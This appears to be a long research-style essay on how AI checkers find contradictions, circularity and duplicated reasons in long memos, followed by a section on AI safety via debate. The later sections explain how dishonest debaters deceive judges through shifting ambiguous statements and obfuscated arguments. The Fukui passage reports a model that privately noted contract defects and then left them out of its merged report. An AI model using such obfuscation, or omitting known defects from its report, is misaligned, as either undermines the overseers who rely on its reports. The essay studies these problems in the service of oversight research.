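| Higher water tariffs | Raises the price households pay per litre | None | Households use less | Higher bills |
| Charging households more per litre | Raises the price households pay per litre | None | Households use less | Higher bills |
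| Doing nothing | Nothing | None | None | Water shortages |

The two ways of charging more match in every column, so the checker reports a duplicate. To fill in the table, the checker also has to look up what "tariff" means in the memo. If "tariff" meant a fixed monthly charge, the rows would differ, because using less water wouldn't reduce a household's bill.

### Tracing each reason to its source

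Neither wording nor meaning shows whether two reasons share their evidence. To find that out, a checker has to trace them:

1. List every reason with the sources it cites.
2. Find out what each source relies on, and continue until reaching an original observation or somebody's own judgement.
3. Note any methods or assumptions that several sources share, even if their data are separate.
4. Suppose that each shared item is wrong, and see which reasons fail together.

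A memo might cite an engineering report, the minutes of a council meeting and a newspaper article that all say a well has to close. If all three rely on one hydrologist's survey, the memo has only one reason. The same applies to reports from AI agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, a collection of documents or a tool may supply much less than three agents' worth of independent information.

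A second report can add evidence even if it shares a source with the first. If two consultants analyse the same survey separately and agree, an arithmetic error is less likely. The engineer should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first. That ratio is 1 for a copy and 4 for an independent report of the same quality. For the second consultant it might be 1.5, which would turn even odds into 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

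When numerical estimates have normally distributed errors that are equally large on average, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates they are worth. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives it as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Ten forecasts of the electricity price whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth slightly less than two.

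A popular remedy is to tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction by giving models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. The table shows the correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Value in independent reports |
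|---|---|
| 0 (errors are independent) | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the errors were independent, following it moved their answers further from the correct probability, because they threw away real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in that case, but better when the reports were copies. So a checker should show the judge the common source and what, if anything, each later report adds, rather than delete every reason after the first from that source.

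### Testing for circular arguments

AAR, the first reconstruction engine that Ryu and colleagues built, includes a test for circularity. Once the engine has a proof in logic, a model picks out the premises the proof needs and checks whether the conclusion is one of them. If it is, the engine flags the proof as circular and generates a new reconstruction.

This is the right response if the reconstruction introduced the circle, as GPT-5 often did in Kim and colleagues' experiment by adding the conclusion as a premise. But if the author model argued in a circle, a faithful reconstruction has to be circular too. The engine will keep rejecting it and may invent a reason the author never gave. A checker should therefore go back to the text first and report the circle if it finds one there.

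Looking for the conclusion among the premises also misses a premise that restates the conclusion in different words. For example, "no alternative is as good as the plant" and "the plant is the best option" might become different formulas, although they mean the same thing. Testing whether each premise and the conclusion entail each other would catch this.

Longer circles are harder to see because no single step is circular. Page 9 of a memo might cite a consultancy's good record as a reason to trust its population forecast, while page 24 cites the same forecast as proof of that record. To find such a circle, the checker can draw an arrow from each reason to the claim it supports, then look for a path that leads back to its starting point.

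### How much models repeat themselves

An early measurement suggested that models repeat themselves often. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics. They counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were not duplicates, even though the prompt listed the earlier ideas' titles and asked the model not to repeat them.

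The threshold may have exaggerated the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that when two responses answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Si and colleagues used another embedding model and chose their threshold after inspecting examples, so we can't apply those percentages to their result. But they compared later ideas with thousands of earlier ones, and a single false match could remove an idea.

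Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues found strikingly similar answers across 25 models. Its best-known example was a request for a metaphor involving time, for which it reported two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer's group used a model to label what each metaphor compares time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of the original responses they could obtain and in 80.5% of new ones from 15 more recent models, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original ones. The answers were highly repetitive, but the embeddings had been misleading about what was repeated. Neither group measured how often people compare time to a river.

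*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than human ideas in all five datasets it analysed. Those models are old, and the analysis used average cosine similarity, which doesn't show how many ideas were duplicates.

*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts two responses as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The researchers trained a small classifier on human judgements of this, then used it to sort responses into groups. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), the classifier matches human judgements on only 79% of pairs.

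Zhong and colleagues' measure gives partial credit. It compares each research proposal with its closest neighbours and calculates the share of headings that no neighbour matches, with more weight on headings that rarely match. Papers by human researchers scored between 84% and 88%, and none of the six models tested reached the human level in any field. But the prompt made a large difference: on automated research, K2 Horizon scored 38% when it chose its own topics and 80% when Zhong's team assigned them. Someone who wants a memo with distinct options could similarly assign the model writing it a different type of solution for each option.

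Repetition in a model's reasoning needs a different definition, because a step can be new and still unnecessary. *CoTJudger* (2026) marks a step as redundant if it restates or expands an earlier step without adding anything important, while a new intermediate result usually counts as progress. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures the share of steps a program can cut from the end before the model stops reaching the correct answer. If the last 80% can be cut, the redundancy is 0.8. This definition is clear, but it requires a known answer, which the memo doesn't have.

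In *ENTRA*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2026) measure repetition by entropy, which is low when text keeps reusing the same words. They trained two small models to raise the entropy of the less important words in their own reasoning. The models' answers to mathematics problems became 37% to 53% shorter on average, with no loss of accuracy. This measure would be less useful for the memo, because an author model can give one reason five times in different words and keep the entropy high.

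### Repetition that should stay

Summaries are harmless as long as the checker recognises them. If a memo opens with its recommendation and the checker lists that sentence as a premise, the argument will look circular when it isn't.

Independent replications should also stay, however similar they sound. Suppose two teams drill separate test wells, use different methods and report in nearly identical sentences that the water level is falling. An embedding filter would discard one report, and key point analysis would map both to the same point. But if each report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and their errors are independent, the engineer should count both, multiplying starting odds of 1 to 4 by four twice to get 4 to 1.

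Two options can look almost identical and still differ in the one respect that decides the choice. Suppose the memo listed "build the plant and buy electricity at market prices" and "build the plant and buy electricity at a fixed price for thirty years". If the market price doubles after ten years, higher tariffs become cheaper than the first option, but the second, with its price fixed at today's level, remains the cheapest.

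## How well models find faults in long texts

A checker that follows these methods will still miss some faults and report others that aren't there. To measure how often this happens, researchers need texts with known faults, so they usually plant the faults themselves or ask experts to mark them. Most of the work has been on contradictions. Several studies tested models from 2024 and 2025. Their results show what made the task hard but are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

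### Documents with a planted contradiction

ContraDoc, published in 2024 by Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar, is a collection of 891 news articles, Wikipedia entries and stories. Of these, 449 contain one sentence, either added or swapped for an original, that contradicts the rest of the text. The other 442 have no planted contradiction. The documents average fewer than 40 sentences and are far shorter than the desalination memo.

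*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ContraDoc to test whether GPT-4o and a Llama model could tell if a document contradicted itself and identify the sentences responsible. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o answered yes for 76% of the contradictory documents, but also for 40% of the clean ones. When it correctly answered yes, the sentences it quoted included the planted one only 70% of the time.

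The group argues that a user can't verify a "yes" without the right sentences, so a test should score those too. They used three measures:

- The hit rate is the share of contradictory documents in which the model quotes every planted sentence.
- Recall is the average share of the planted sentences that the model quotes, which gives it credit for finding some of them.
- Precision is the average share of the quoted sentences that were planted. A model that quoted the whole document would have a perfect hit rate but very low precision.

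They also proposed a method called redact-and-retry:

1. The model looks for contradictions and quotes the sentences involved.
2. A program deletes those sentences from the document.
3. The model reads the shortened document, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more.
4. The model receives all the sentences it has quoted and keeps those that it still considers inconsistent. It must keep at least one.

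The first three steps raised GPT-4o's hit rate from 54% to 63%, but it quoted more than six sentences per document. The last step cut this to 2.3 sentences but lowered the hit rate to 57%. When GPT-4o rightly answered yes, its precision was 38%. This figure understates its accuracy because ContraDoc marks only one sentence per document as wrong, so a model that correctly quoted both sides of a contradiction would score 50%. Redact-and-retry had no effect on false alarms on clean documents, because the yes-or-no answer comes from the first reading.

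Deleting sentences could also hide a contradiction. If a model wrongly objects to the memo's budget on its first reading and the program deletes it, the prices of the plant and the pipeline no longer conflict with anything. The last step has a similar weakness, because the model sees only the quoted sentences and would miss an exception that the author made elsewhere.

In a test by Tan and colleagues, GPT-4o was much better at finding one contradiction in a document than at finding two. They joined pairs of contradictory documents to make 224 longer ones, each with two planted sentences. They asked GPT-4o several times whether each document contained a contradiction and pooled its quotations. It answered yes for 88% of the documents but quoted both planted sentences in only 5%. The average recall implies that it quoted exactly one of them in about 69%. So when a checker correctly reports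 one contradiction in a memo, the judge can't infer that it's the only one.

The newest ContraDoc results, from October 2026, appear in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. Its accuracy averaged across the two kinds of document was 78%, compared with 68% for GPT-4o with the plain prompt. But GPT-4o reached 76% when Tan and colleagues had it review its first answer and change that answer unless it was very confident.

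That is surprisingly little progress for two years, probably in part because of how Liu and colleagues ran the test. They asked GPT-6 Sol for only a verdict and a probability, and it took about two seconds per text. It might well do better if it had to reason at length and quote its evidence. On the other hand, nobody checked whether its correct verdicts were about the planted sentence, and nearly a third of GPT-4o's were not.

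GPT-6 Sol's success depended heavily on the kind of contradiction.

| Planted contradiction | Share GPT-6 Sol found |
|---|---|
| A new sentence added to the text | 93% |
| A sentence that replaces an original one | 53% |
| A negation or a changed number | 90% |
| A changed fact or detail | 71% |
| A changed opinion or emotion | 40% |

Contradictions made by adding a sentence are presumably easier to find than those made by replacing one, because the statement they contradict is still in the text, often in nearly the same words. A replacement sentence may conflict only with something the document implies. A model's contradictions in its own writing are probably more like those made by replacement, since a competent writer rarely states something and then flatly denies it.

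Liu and colleagues also tested five decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each but write no text. On ContraDoc, the best of these was Perplexity's, which raised false alarms on only 5% of the clean documents and cost less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Sol. However, it missed 45% of the contradictory documents, so using it to choose which texts to check more closely would leave out nearly half of those with contradictions.

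Another of their tests used ROSCOE, a collection of 755 short pieces of step-by-step reasoning written by models, so it is closer to the contradictions that models introduce themselves. Annotators had marked 89 of the pieces as clearly contradictory. GPT-6 Sol missed 63% of these and flagged 7% of the others. Its average accuracy was 84% on school arithmetic but between 48% and 61% on reading and inference problems, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators' label also covered incoherent reasoning, so some of the items that GPT-6 Sol missed may not be strict contradictions. Even so, the pieces are only a few sentences long, and a model writing a memo has far more earlier text to forget.

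### Whole scientific papers

A scientific paper is a closer match for the memo, because it is long and dense, and nobody has planted faults in it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test using 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. In November 2025, the researchers gave each full paper to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each company, with a long questionnaire that included a question about contradictions.

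The two OpenAI models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But according to the researchers, the models' two most persistent weaknesses were finding contradictions and judging a study's methods. When asked about each paper's limitations, the models were also less likely than the experts to mention possible errors or missing information. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently rated the papers more favourably than the experts did.

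The researchers couldn't compare error rates on contradictions with the experts' rates, because only one trainee had answered that question and had then discussed the answers with the team. But the test suggests that a model can summarise and assess a paper about as well as a specialist and still overlook its contradictions. So even if the checker answered other questions about the desalination memo well, the judge would have little evidence of whether it had noticed that the budget doesn't add up.

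### Five agents who each read a part

One way to review a very long text is to give each of several copies of a model a few sections and then combine their reviews. Some AI products do this without telling the user. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tested how this affects a system's ability to find contradictions between sections.

The study, from May 2026, used four documents: an investment fund's prospectus, a software licence and joint development agreement, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. Fukui planted four conflicts in each document, always between distant sections that raised no problems when read alone. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration, while another gives the Tokyo District Court exclusive jurisdiction over termination.

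In one condition, a single copy of the model read the whole document and wrote a review. In the other, five agents each reviewed their own sections, and the system merged their reviews into one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the answer key to decide which conflicts each final review identified. Fukui ran every model 40 times in each condition, which gave each model 160 chances to find a conflict. The five-agent system also reviewed clean versions of the documents 24 times with each model.

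| Model | Found by one reader | Found by five agents | False alarms with five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning | 76.9% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 0% |
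| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |

Every model that could find the conflicts on its own lost at least two-thirds of that ability when five agents shared the reading. Llama could hardly find them in either condition.

Before publishing, Fukui discovered that the labels telling each agent which sections to read came from an earlier project and didn't match these documents. Fukui repeated the experiment with correct labels and gave the two sections of each conflict to different agents. Detection fell from 87.5% with one reader to 15.0% with five agents, so the wrong labels can't explain the drop. The repeat covered only two of the documents and one model, Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. Each percentage is based on 80 trials, but these covered only eight conflicts, tested ten times each.

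Some drop was inevitable, since an agent that has read only the arbitration clause has no information about the court in Tokyo. Merging the reviews recovered little of that drop, which is the more useful result. A review that calls the arbitration clause clear and enforceable omits the details a reader would need to notice the conflict. If the agents returned lists of claims instead of reviews, a checker could search the combined list for conflicts, for example with QXR. Fukui didn't test this arrangement, but it would at least give the same checker both clauses.

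With five agents, newer Claude models missed fewer conflicts but raised more false alarms, and the false alarms are harder to interpret. Fukui measures separately how well a model distinguishes contradictory documents from clean ones and how much evidence it needs before it reports a conflict. On the first measure, the oldest Claude model scored 0.59 and the newest configuration 0.66, which is nearly the same. On the second, the score fell from 1.86 for the oldest to 0.96 for the newest. The change therefore seems to be mainly that newer models report conflicts more readily, though Fukui chose this analysis after seeing the data. The number of runs with at least one false alarm rose from 1 in 24 to 6 in 24, an increase that could be due to chance.

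Fukui gives no false-alarm rate for the single reader, so we can't tell how many imaginary conflicts it reported along with the real ones. The false-alarm rates for five agents may be too low. Fukui scored the clean documents in the same way as the others, apparently by looking for the same four conflicts. If so, any other invented conflicts weren't counted. Fukui gave Haiku only the first 8,000 characters of each report, which could account for some of the drop in detection if the merged reports were longer than the single reader's.

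The agents also had to work as a group, and in the transcripts they spend much of their time discussing whether an absent colleague has been treated fairly, which wouldn't happen in a plain document review. In one run, Opus 4.7 wrote in its private notes that every imbalance in the licence agreement favoured the same party, yet the merged report mentioned none of the four conflicts. Fukui concludes that the model saw the defects and didn't mind them. That seems too strong, because a reader can notice that a contract is one-sided without noticing that two of its clauses can't both apply.

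### Recognising a flaw and naming it

A model can also reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FindTheFlaws*, using long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Experts had confirmed which solutions were correct and described the errors in the others. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 judged whether each solution was correct and described any error they found. A Claude model then compared each description with the expert's.

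The table gives the best model's score on each task for some of the material.

| Material | Recognising flawed solutions (F1, maximum 1) | Naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Mathematics questions | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasons | not tested | 40% |

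We can't subtract the last column from F1, because F1 covers both correct and flawed solutions while the last column covers only flawed ones. But the models ranked differently on the two tasks. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but clearly worse at naming the flaw.

The last row matters most for the memo. Suppose a sorting program fails when two entries are equal, and somebody argues that it doesn't work because it fails on an empty list. The verdict is right, but the argument for it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues found that both models and people often missed errors in arguments like this. A wrong answer strongly suggests an error in the reasoning, but the models didn't have that hint here, and nobody has it on conceptual questions.

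Still, the 40% may understate the models' ability. When experts did the same task, their descriptions matched the reference only 26% of the time. A bad argument can have several faults, and a model that names a real one gets no credit if the reference describes another. Scoring a checker on the memo against a single reader's list of faults would have the same problem.

On the science questions, Recchia and colleagues also gave OpenAI's model o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the expert's description 79% of the time, ten percentage points more than the best model's did without the correct solution. The memo has no correct version to compare it with.

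### Judging objections to conceptual arguments

A judge who receives a reported fault has to decide whether it is real and how much it matters. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the collection of expert-rated arguments that Cooper and Oesterheld's group built, is the best measure of how well models do this on conceptual questions. Each item pairs a text that takes a position with a critique, which is a written objection to that text. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. By August 2026, the collection had 560 positions and 1,461 critiques.

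Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 in several respects:

- Centrality is how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness is the share of the critique's own statements that are true.
- Clarity is how precisely a careful reader can tell what the critique is arguing.
- Dead weight is the share of the critique that contributes nothing to its argument.

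Raters also note whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and they give it an overall rating. Multiplying strength by centrality gives how much the critique refutes the position. Raters often disagree about how to divide a weakness between the two, so the group scores models using only the product.

A critique has a centrality of 1 if it targets an assumption the whole argument depends on, and less if it targets a premise that only adds support. Suppose the memo gives population growth and the closing of a well as independent reasons for a new water supply, and each has a 50% chance of making one necessary. Together they make the need 75% likely. Refuting either reason lowers that to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of just one reason has a centrality of about one third.

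Under the rating instructions, a critique that only calls a claim unjustified gets a low strength rating unless the claim is obviously suspect. A checker that reports an unargued assumption should therefore give reasons to doubt it. For example, "The memo doesn't justify its electricity price" would score poorly, while a critique that gave reasons to expect higher prices would score much better.

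One position in the collection is that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises. The example is this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Everything she believes is true. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique attacks the second premise, that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. This is a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

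Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. It identified the first premise as a description of a belief, but still accepted the objection that the premise contains a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

The experts don't always agree either. In one test, four to six of them independently rated the same 52 critiques, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Each expert's initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the separate ratings. The ratings from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. This comparison favours the experts somewhat, because they helped set the final average.

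Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. Most of the initial ones came from different readings of the position or the critique, or from different views on how much detail a refutation needs. This is encouraging for having people judge faults in a memo, but few organisations can spend eight hours on 52 objections.

In 2025, extended reasoning barely helped models rate critiques. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in a different order from an expert, giving more weight to pairs the expert had rated very differently. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173. Extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are well within the margin of error. Their best guess was that models had learned to reason mainly on mathematics and programming,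 and that this skill didn't carry over.

Newer models score higher. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues published the Conceptual Reasoning Index, in which LMCA counts for 60%. The other 40% is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, and multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, on a scale where guessing would score 0.

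The group estimates that the highest achievable index score is about 91. A model's LMCA score, according to Epoch AI, is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings contain noise, even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. Perfect scores on the other two tests would bring the index to 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and the group loosely expects models to approach the LMCA ceiling in the second half of 2027. The group ran every model at maximum effort, so the index doesn't show whether extended reasoning now helps.

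A high score would show that a model is a good judge of objections, but not that it can find them, because LMCA always gives the model the critique. The group has a way to score critiques that models write, but these scores aren't part of the index yet. The collection may also reward superficial cues. In the 2025 version, the long critiques written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the style.

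### Reports that find nothing

If a checker reports that the memo's budget doesn't cover the plant and the pipeline, the judge can verify this without trusting the checker, by looking up the three claims and adding two numbers. But if the checker reports that the memo has no contradictions, the judge has no specific claims to look up, and can only repeat the search or rely on the checker's record.

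Suppose that 100 of 200 memos contain a contradiction and that the checker has GPT-6 Sol's error rates on ContraDoc. It flags 69 of the contradictory memos and passes 31, and it flags 13 of the clean memos and passes 87. The judge can weed out the 13 false alarms by reading the passages that the checker points to, but the checker's output doesn't distinguish the 31 contradictory memos it passed from the 87 clean ones. About a quarter of the memos that pass therefore contain a contradiction. The share is probably higher for long memos, which have more room for contradictions. If 160 of the 200 memos were contradictory, well over half of those that passed would be.

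A clean report from agents who have each read only part of a text is very weak evidence that its sections don't conflict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a memo contains a particular conflict between two sections. At the detection rates in Fukui's repeat experiment, and ignoring false alarms, a clean report from one reader who read the whole memo lowers that chance to 11%. A clean report from five agents who each read a part lowers it only to 46%.

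The wording of a clean report doesn't help much either. Fukui tried to measure how often the merged reports wrongly reassured the reader, but an automated judge was right in only 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged, depending on the prompt. A model's stated confidence isn't a reliable substitute. Across all of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its wrong answers.

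Liu and colleagues found that models tend to miss the same contradictions, which limits how much a second checker helps. If two checkers each missed 31% of the contradictory memos and their errors were independent, only about 10% would get past both. But in the contradiction tests, GPT-6 Sol and the Perplexity model both failed on about half of the items that at least one of them got wrong. Passing the Perplexity model's least confident verdicts to other decision models did not help.

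Some reported faults are harder to check than the budget. To confirm "The memo never argues for its electricity price," a judge would have to read all forty pages. If the report is wrong, the author model can refute it by pointing to the passage with the argument, which is easy to check. Reported contradictions can also be hard to confirm, though less so, because the judge needs to know that the author doesn't withdraw one of the claims later. Even straightforward checks take time. LMCA's experts needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short position and critique, so thirty reported faults could take most of a working day.

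In one special case, a checker can provide evidence that there is no fault. It can show that a list of claims is consistent by describing a situation in which they are all true. If the author model raised the budget to $450 million, a solver could return $300 million for the plant and $150 million for the pipeline, and the judge could confirm that these figures satisfy every budget claim. This would not show that the formulas given to the solver represent the memo accurately, nor would it rule out duplicated options or unargued assumptions.

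A reviewer can also estimate how far to trust a clean report by planting faults in a copy of the memo. If the checker finds 16 out of 20, it probably has a fair chance of noticing similar faults that the author model made. It may do worse on other kinds. GPT-6 Sol did far better on ContraDoc's added sentences than on its replaced ones, so a reviewer who plants only the easy kind will trust the checker too much.

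## Debate between models over an argument

If a checker reports that claims 1 and 2 of the desalination memo conflict, the judge still has to find out whether another page resolves the conflict. Debate gives that work to a second model, which defends the memo while the checker attacks it.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The basic game has four rules:

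1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which each may attack the other's claims.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a model facing a capable opponent does best by being honest, and the judge has to understand only the point on which the exchange ends. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested by experiment in any particular setting. In many later experiments, a weaker model judges instead of a person.

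### How a dispute narrows to one passage

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models debate where someone should go on vacation. The first model proposes Alaska, and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to check one fact about passports and doesn't need to compare beaches or prices. If the first model had switched to Hawaii instead of answering the point about Bali, it would have lost.

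A full comparison of destinations would include every argument and counterargument, but the judge sees only one path through them. That path is good evidence about the rest only if both models made their best moves. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate the moves in a game of Go between two professionals can still conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

Debate can quickly narrow a long argument to a single disputed step. If an argument has 64 steps, the defender states what the first 32 establish, and the critic says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after six rounds one step is left for the judge. An argument with a thousand steps would take ten rounds.

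Irving and colleagues also have a mathematical result about which problems debate can settle. A judge who can run only fast checks, and who examines one model's answer, can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is believed to be much larger than the first. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and this assumption matters a great deal.

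When a text is too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report, the debaters show the judge short passages from it. This works only if they can't fake the passages, so a program should check every quotation against the original. Two contradictory claims may be far apart, for example on pages 6 and 30, so the critic should quote both at the start rather than narrow the search by halving the pages.

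### The memo's faults in a debate

The budget is the easiest case. The critic quotes the $400 million budget, the $300 million plant and the $150 million pipeline, and points out that the plant and pipeline together cost $450 million. The defender's best reply would be to quote a sentence showing that the city plans to borrow the other $50 million. If the memo contains no such sentence, the judge only has to check the three quotations and the addition.

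For the self-undermining premise, the critic quotes claim 1, that nobody can plan on long-range rainfall forecasts, and claim 2, which relies on one. The defender might find a later page that withdraws claim 1. If there isn't one, it might argue that the case for a new supply rests on uncertainty about rainfall. The critic can then point to the wording of claim 2, which gives the forecast itself as the reason. The judge has to interpret only one short sentence.

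The critic argues that claim 6 lists the same option twice. As evidence, it quotes the list and the passage that defines the tariff as the price households pay per litre. The defender then has to describe a case in which the city carries out one of the two listed options without the other. A fixed monthly charge would be such a case, but the memo's definition of the tariff excludes it.

The dispute over electricity prices also starts in the text. The defender has every reason to quote any passage where the memo argues for constant prices, so the judge doesn't have to search for one. If the defender is good at searching and quotes nothing, that is fairly good evidence that no such passage exists.

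After that, quoting the memo no longer helps the judge. The critic says that electricity may cost at least 40% more on average over the next thirty years, in which case the plant would no longer be the single cheapest option. The defender says that this is unlikely. Both can cite past bills and published forecasts, but these can't establish what electricity will cost in year twenty. The debate has narrowed a question about a forty-page memo to a question about one assumption, and the judge still has to decide how plausible that assumption is.

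### When nobody can find the false step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with people as both debaters and judges, many on physics questions. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To expose such changes of meaning, the new rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate.

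The researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments split into so many plausible steps that nobody can locate the false one. Suppose the defender supports a false conclusion with a hundred subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold, and exactly one is false. The critic has other evidence showing that the conclusion is wrong, but neither model can identify the false subclaim, so each one looks 99% likely to be true.

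If the critic has to choose one of a hundred subclaims to attack and can't tell which one is false, it has a 1% chance of choosing correctly. Otherwise the judge examines a true subclaim and sides with the defender. If each subclaim rests on a hundred more, and only one of those beneath the false subclaim is false, the critic's chance of finding the error falls to 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose an honest defender has a hundred true subclaims, and a dishonest critic insists that one of them must be wrong. The judge sees almost the same debate: a long argument, a critic who can't point to a mistake, and a spot check that finds nothing. Siding with the defender in such debates rewards obfuscation, but siding with the critic means rejecting good arguments too.

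Knowing that each of the hundred subclaims looks 99% likely doesn't help the judge decide whether they are all true. If the subclaims were independent, the chance of that would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If exactly one is false and the judge can't tell which, each still looks 99% likely, but the chance that they are all true is zero.

Barnes and Christiano use a very large number to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one in every round could find the factors. They doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. In their physics debates, honest arguments were harder to tell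 from dishonest ones because both were long. One honest argument had around thirty claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to side with the honest debater.

A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, then argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has probably assumed several false subclaims, which make the answer easy to defend. An author model might do much the same without intending to deceive, by adding plausible support for a recommendation it has already made.

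Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if random checks could find its flaws. The argument must be short enough for a search to find a single error, or robust enough that it can be wrong only if it contains many errors.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changed who has to find the error. The main theorem in the first version, published in 2025, had a mistake. Three researchers who later joined the project found it and fixed it with a new definition of stability.

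The prover defends an answer, and the estimator gives probabilities:

1. The prover states whether the claim under debate is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely different combinations of them are.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
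5. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until only a claim that the judge can decide directly is left.

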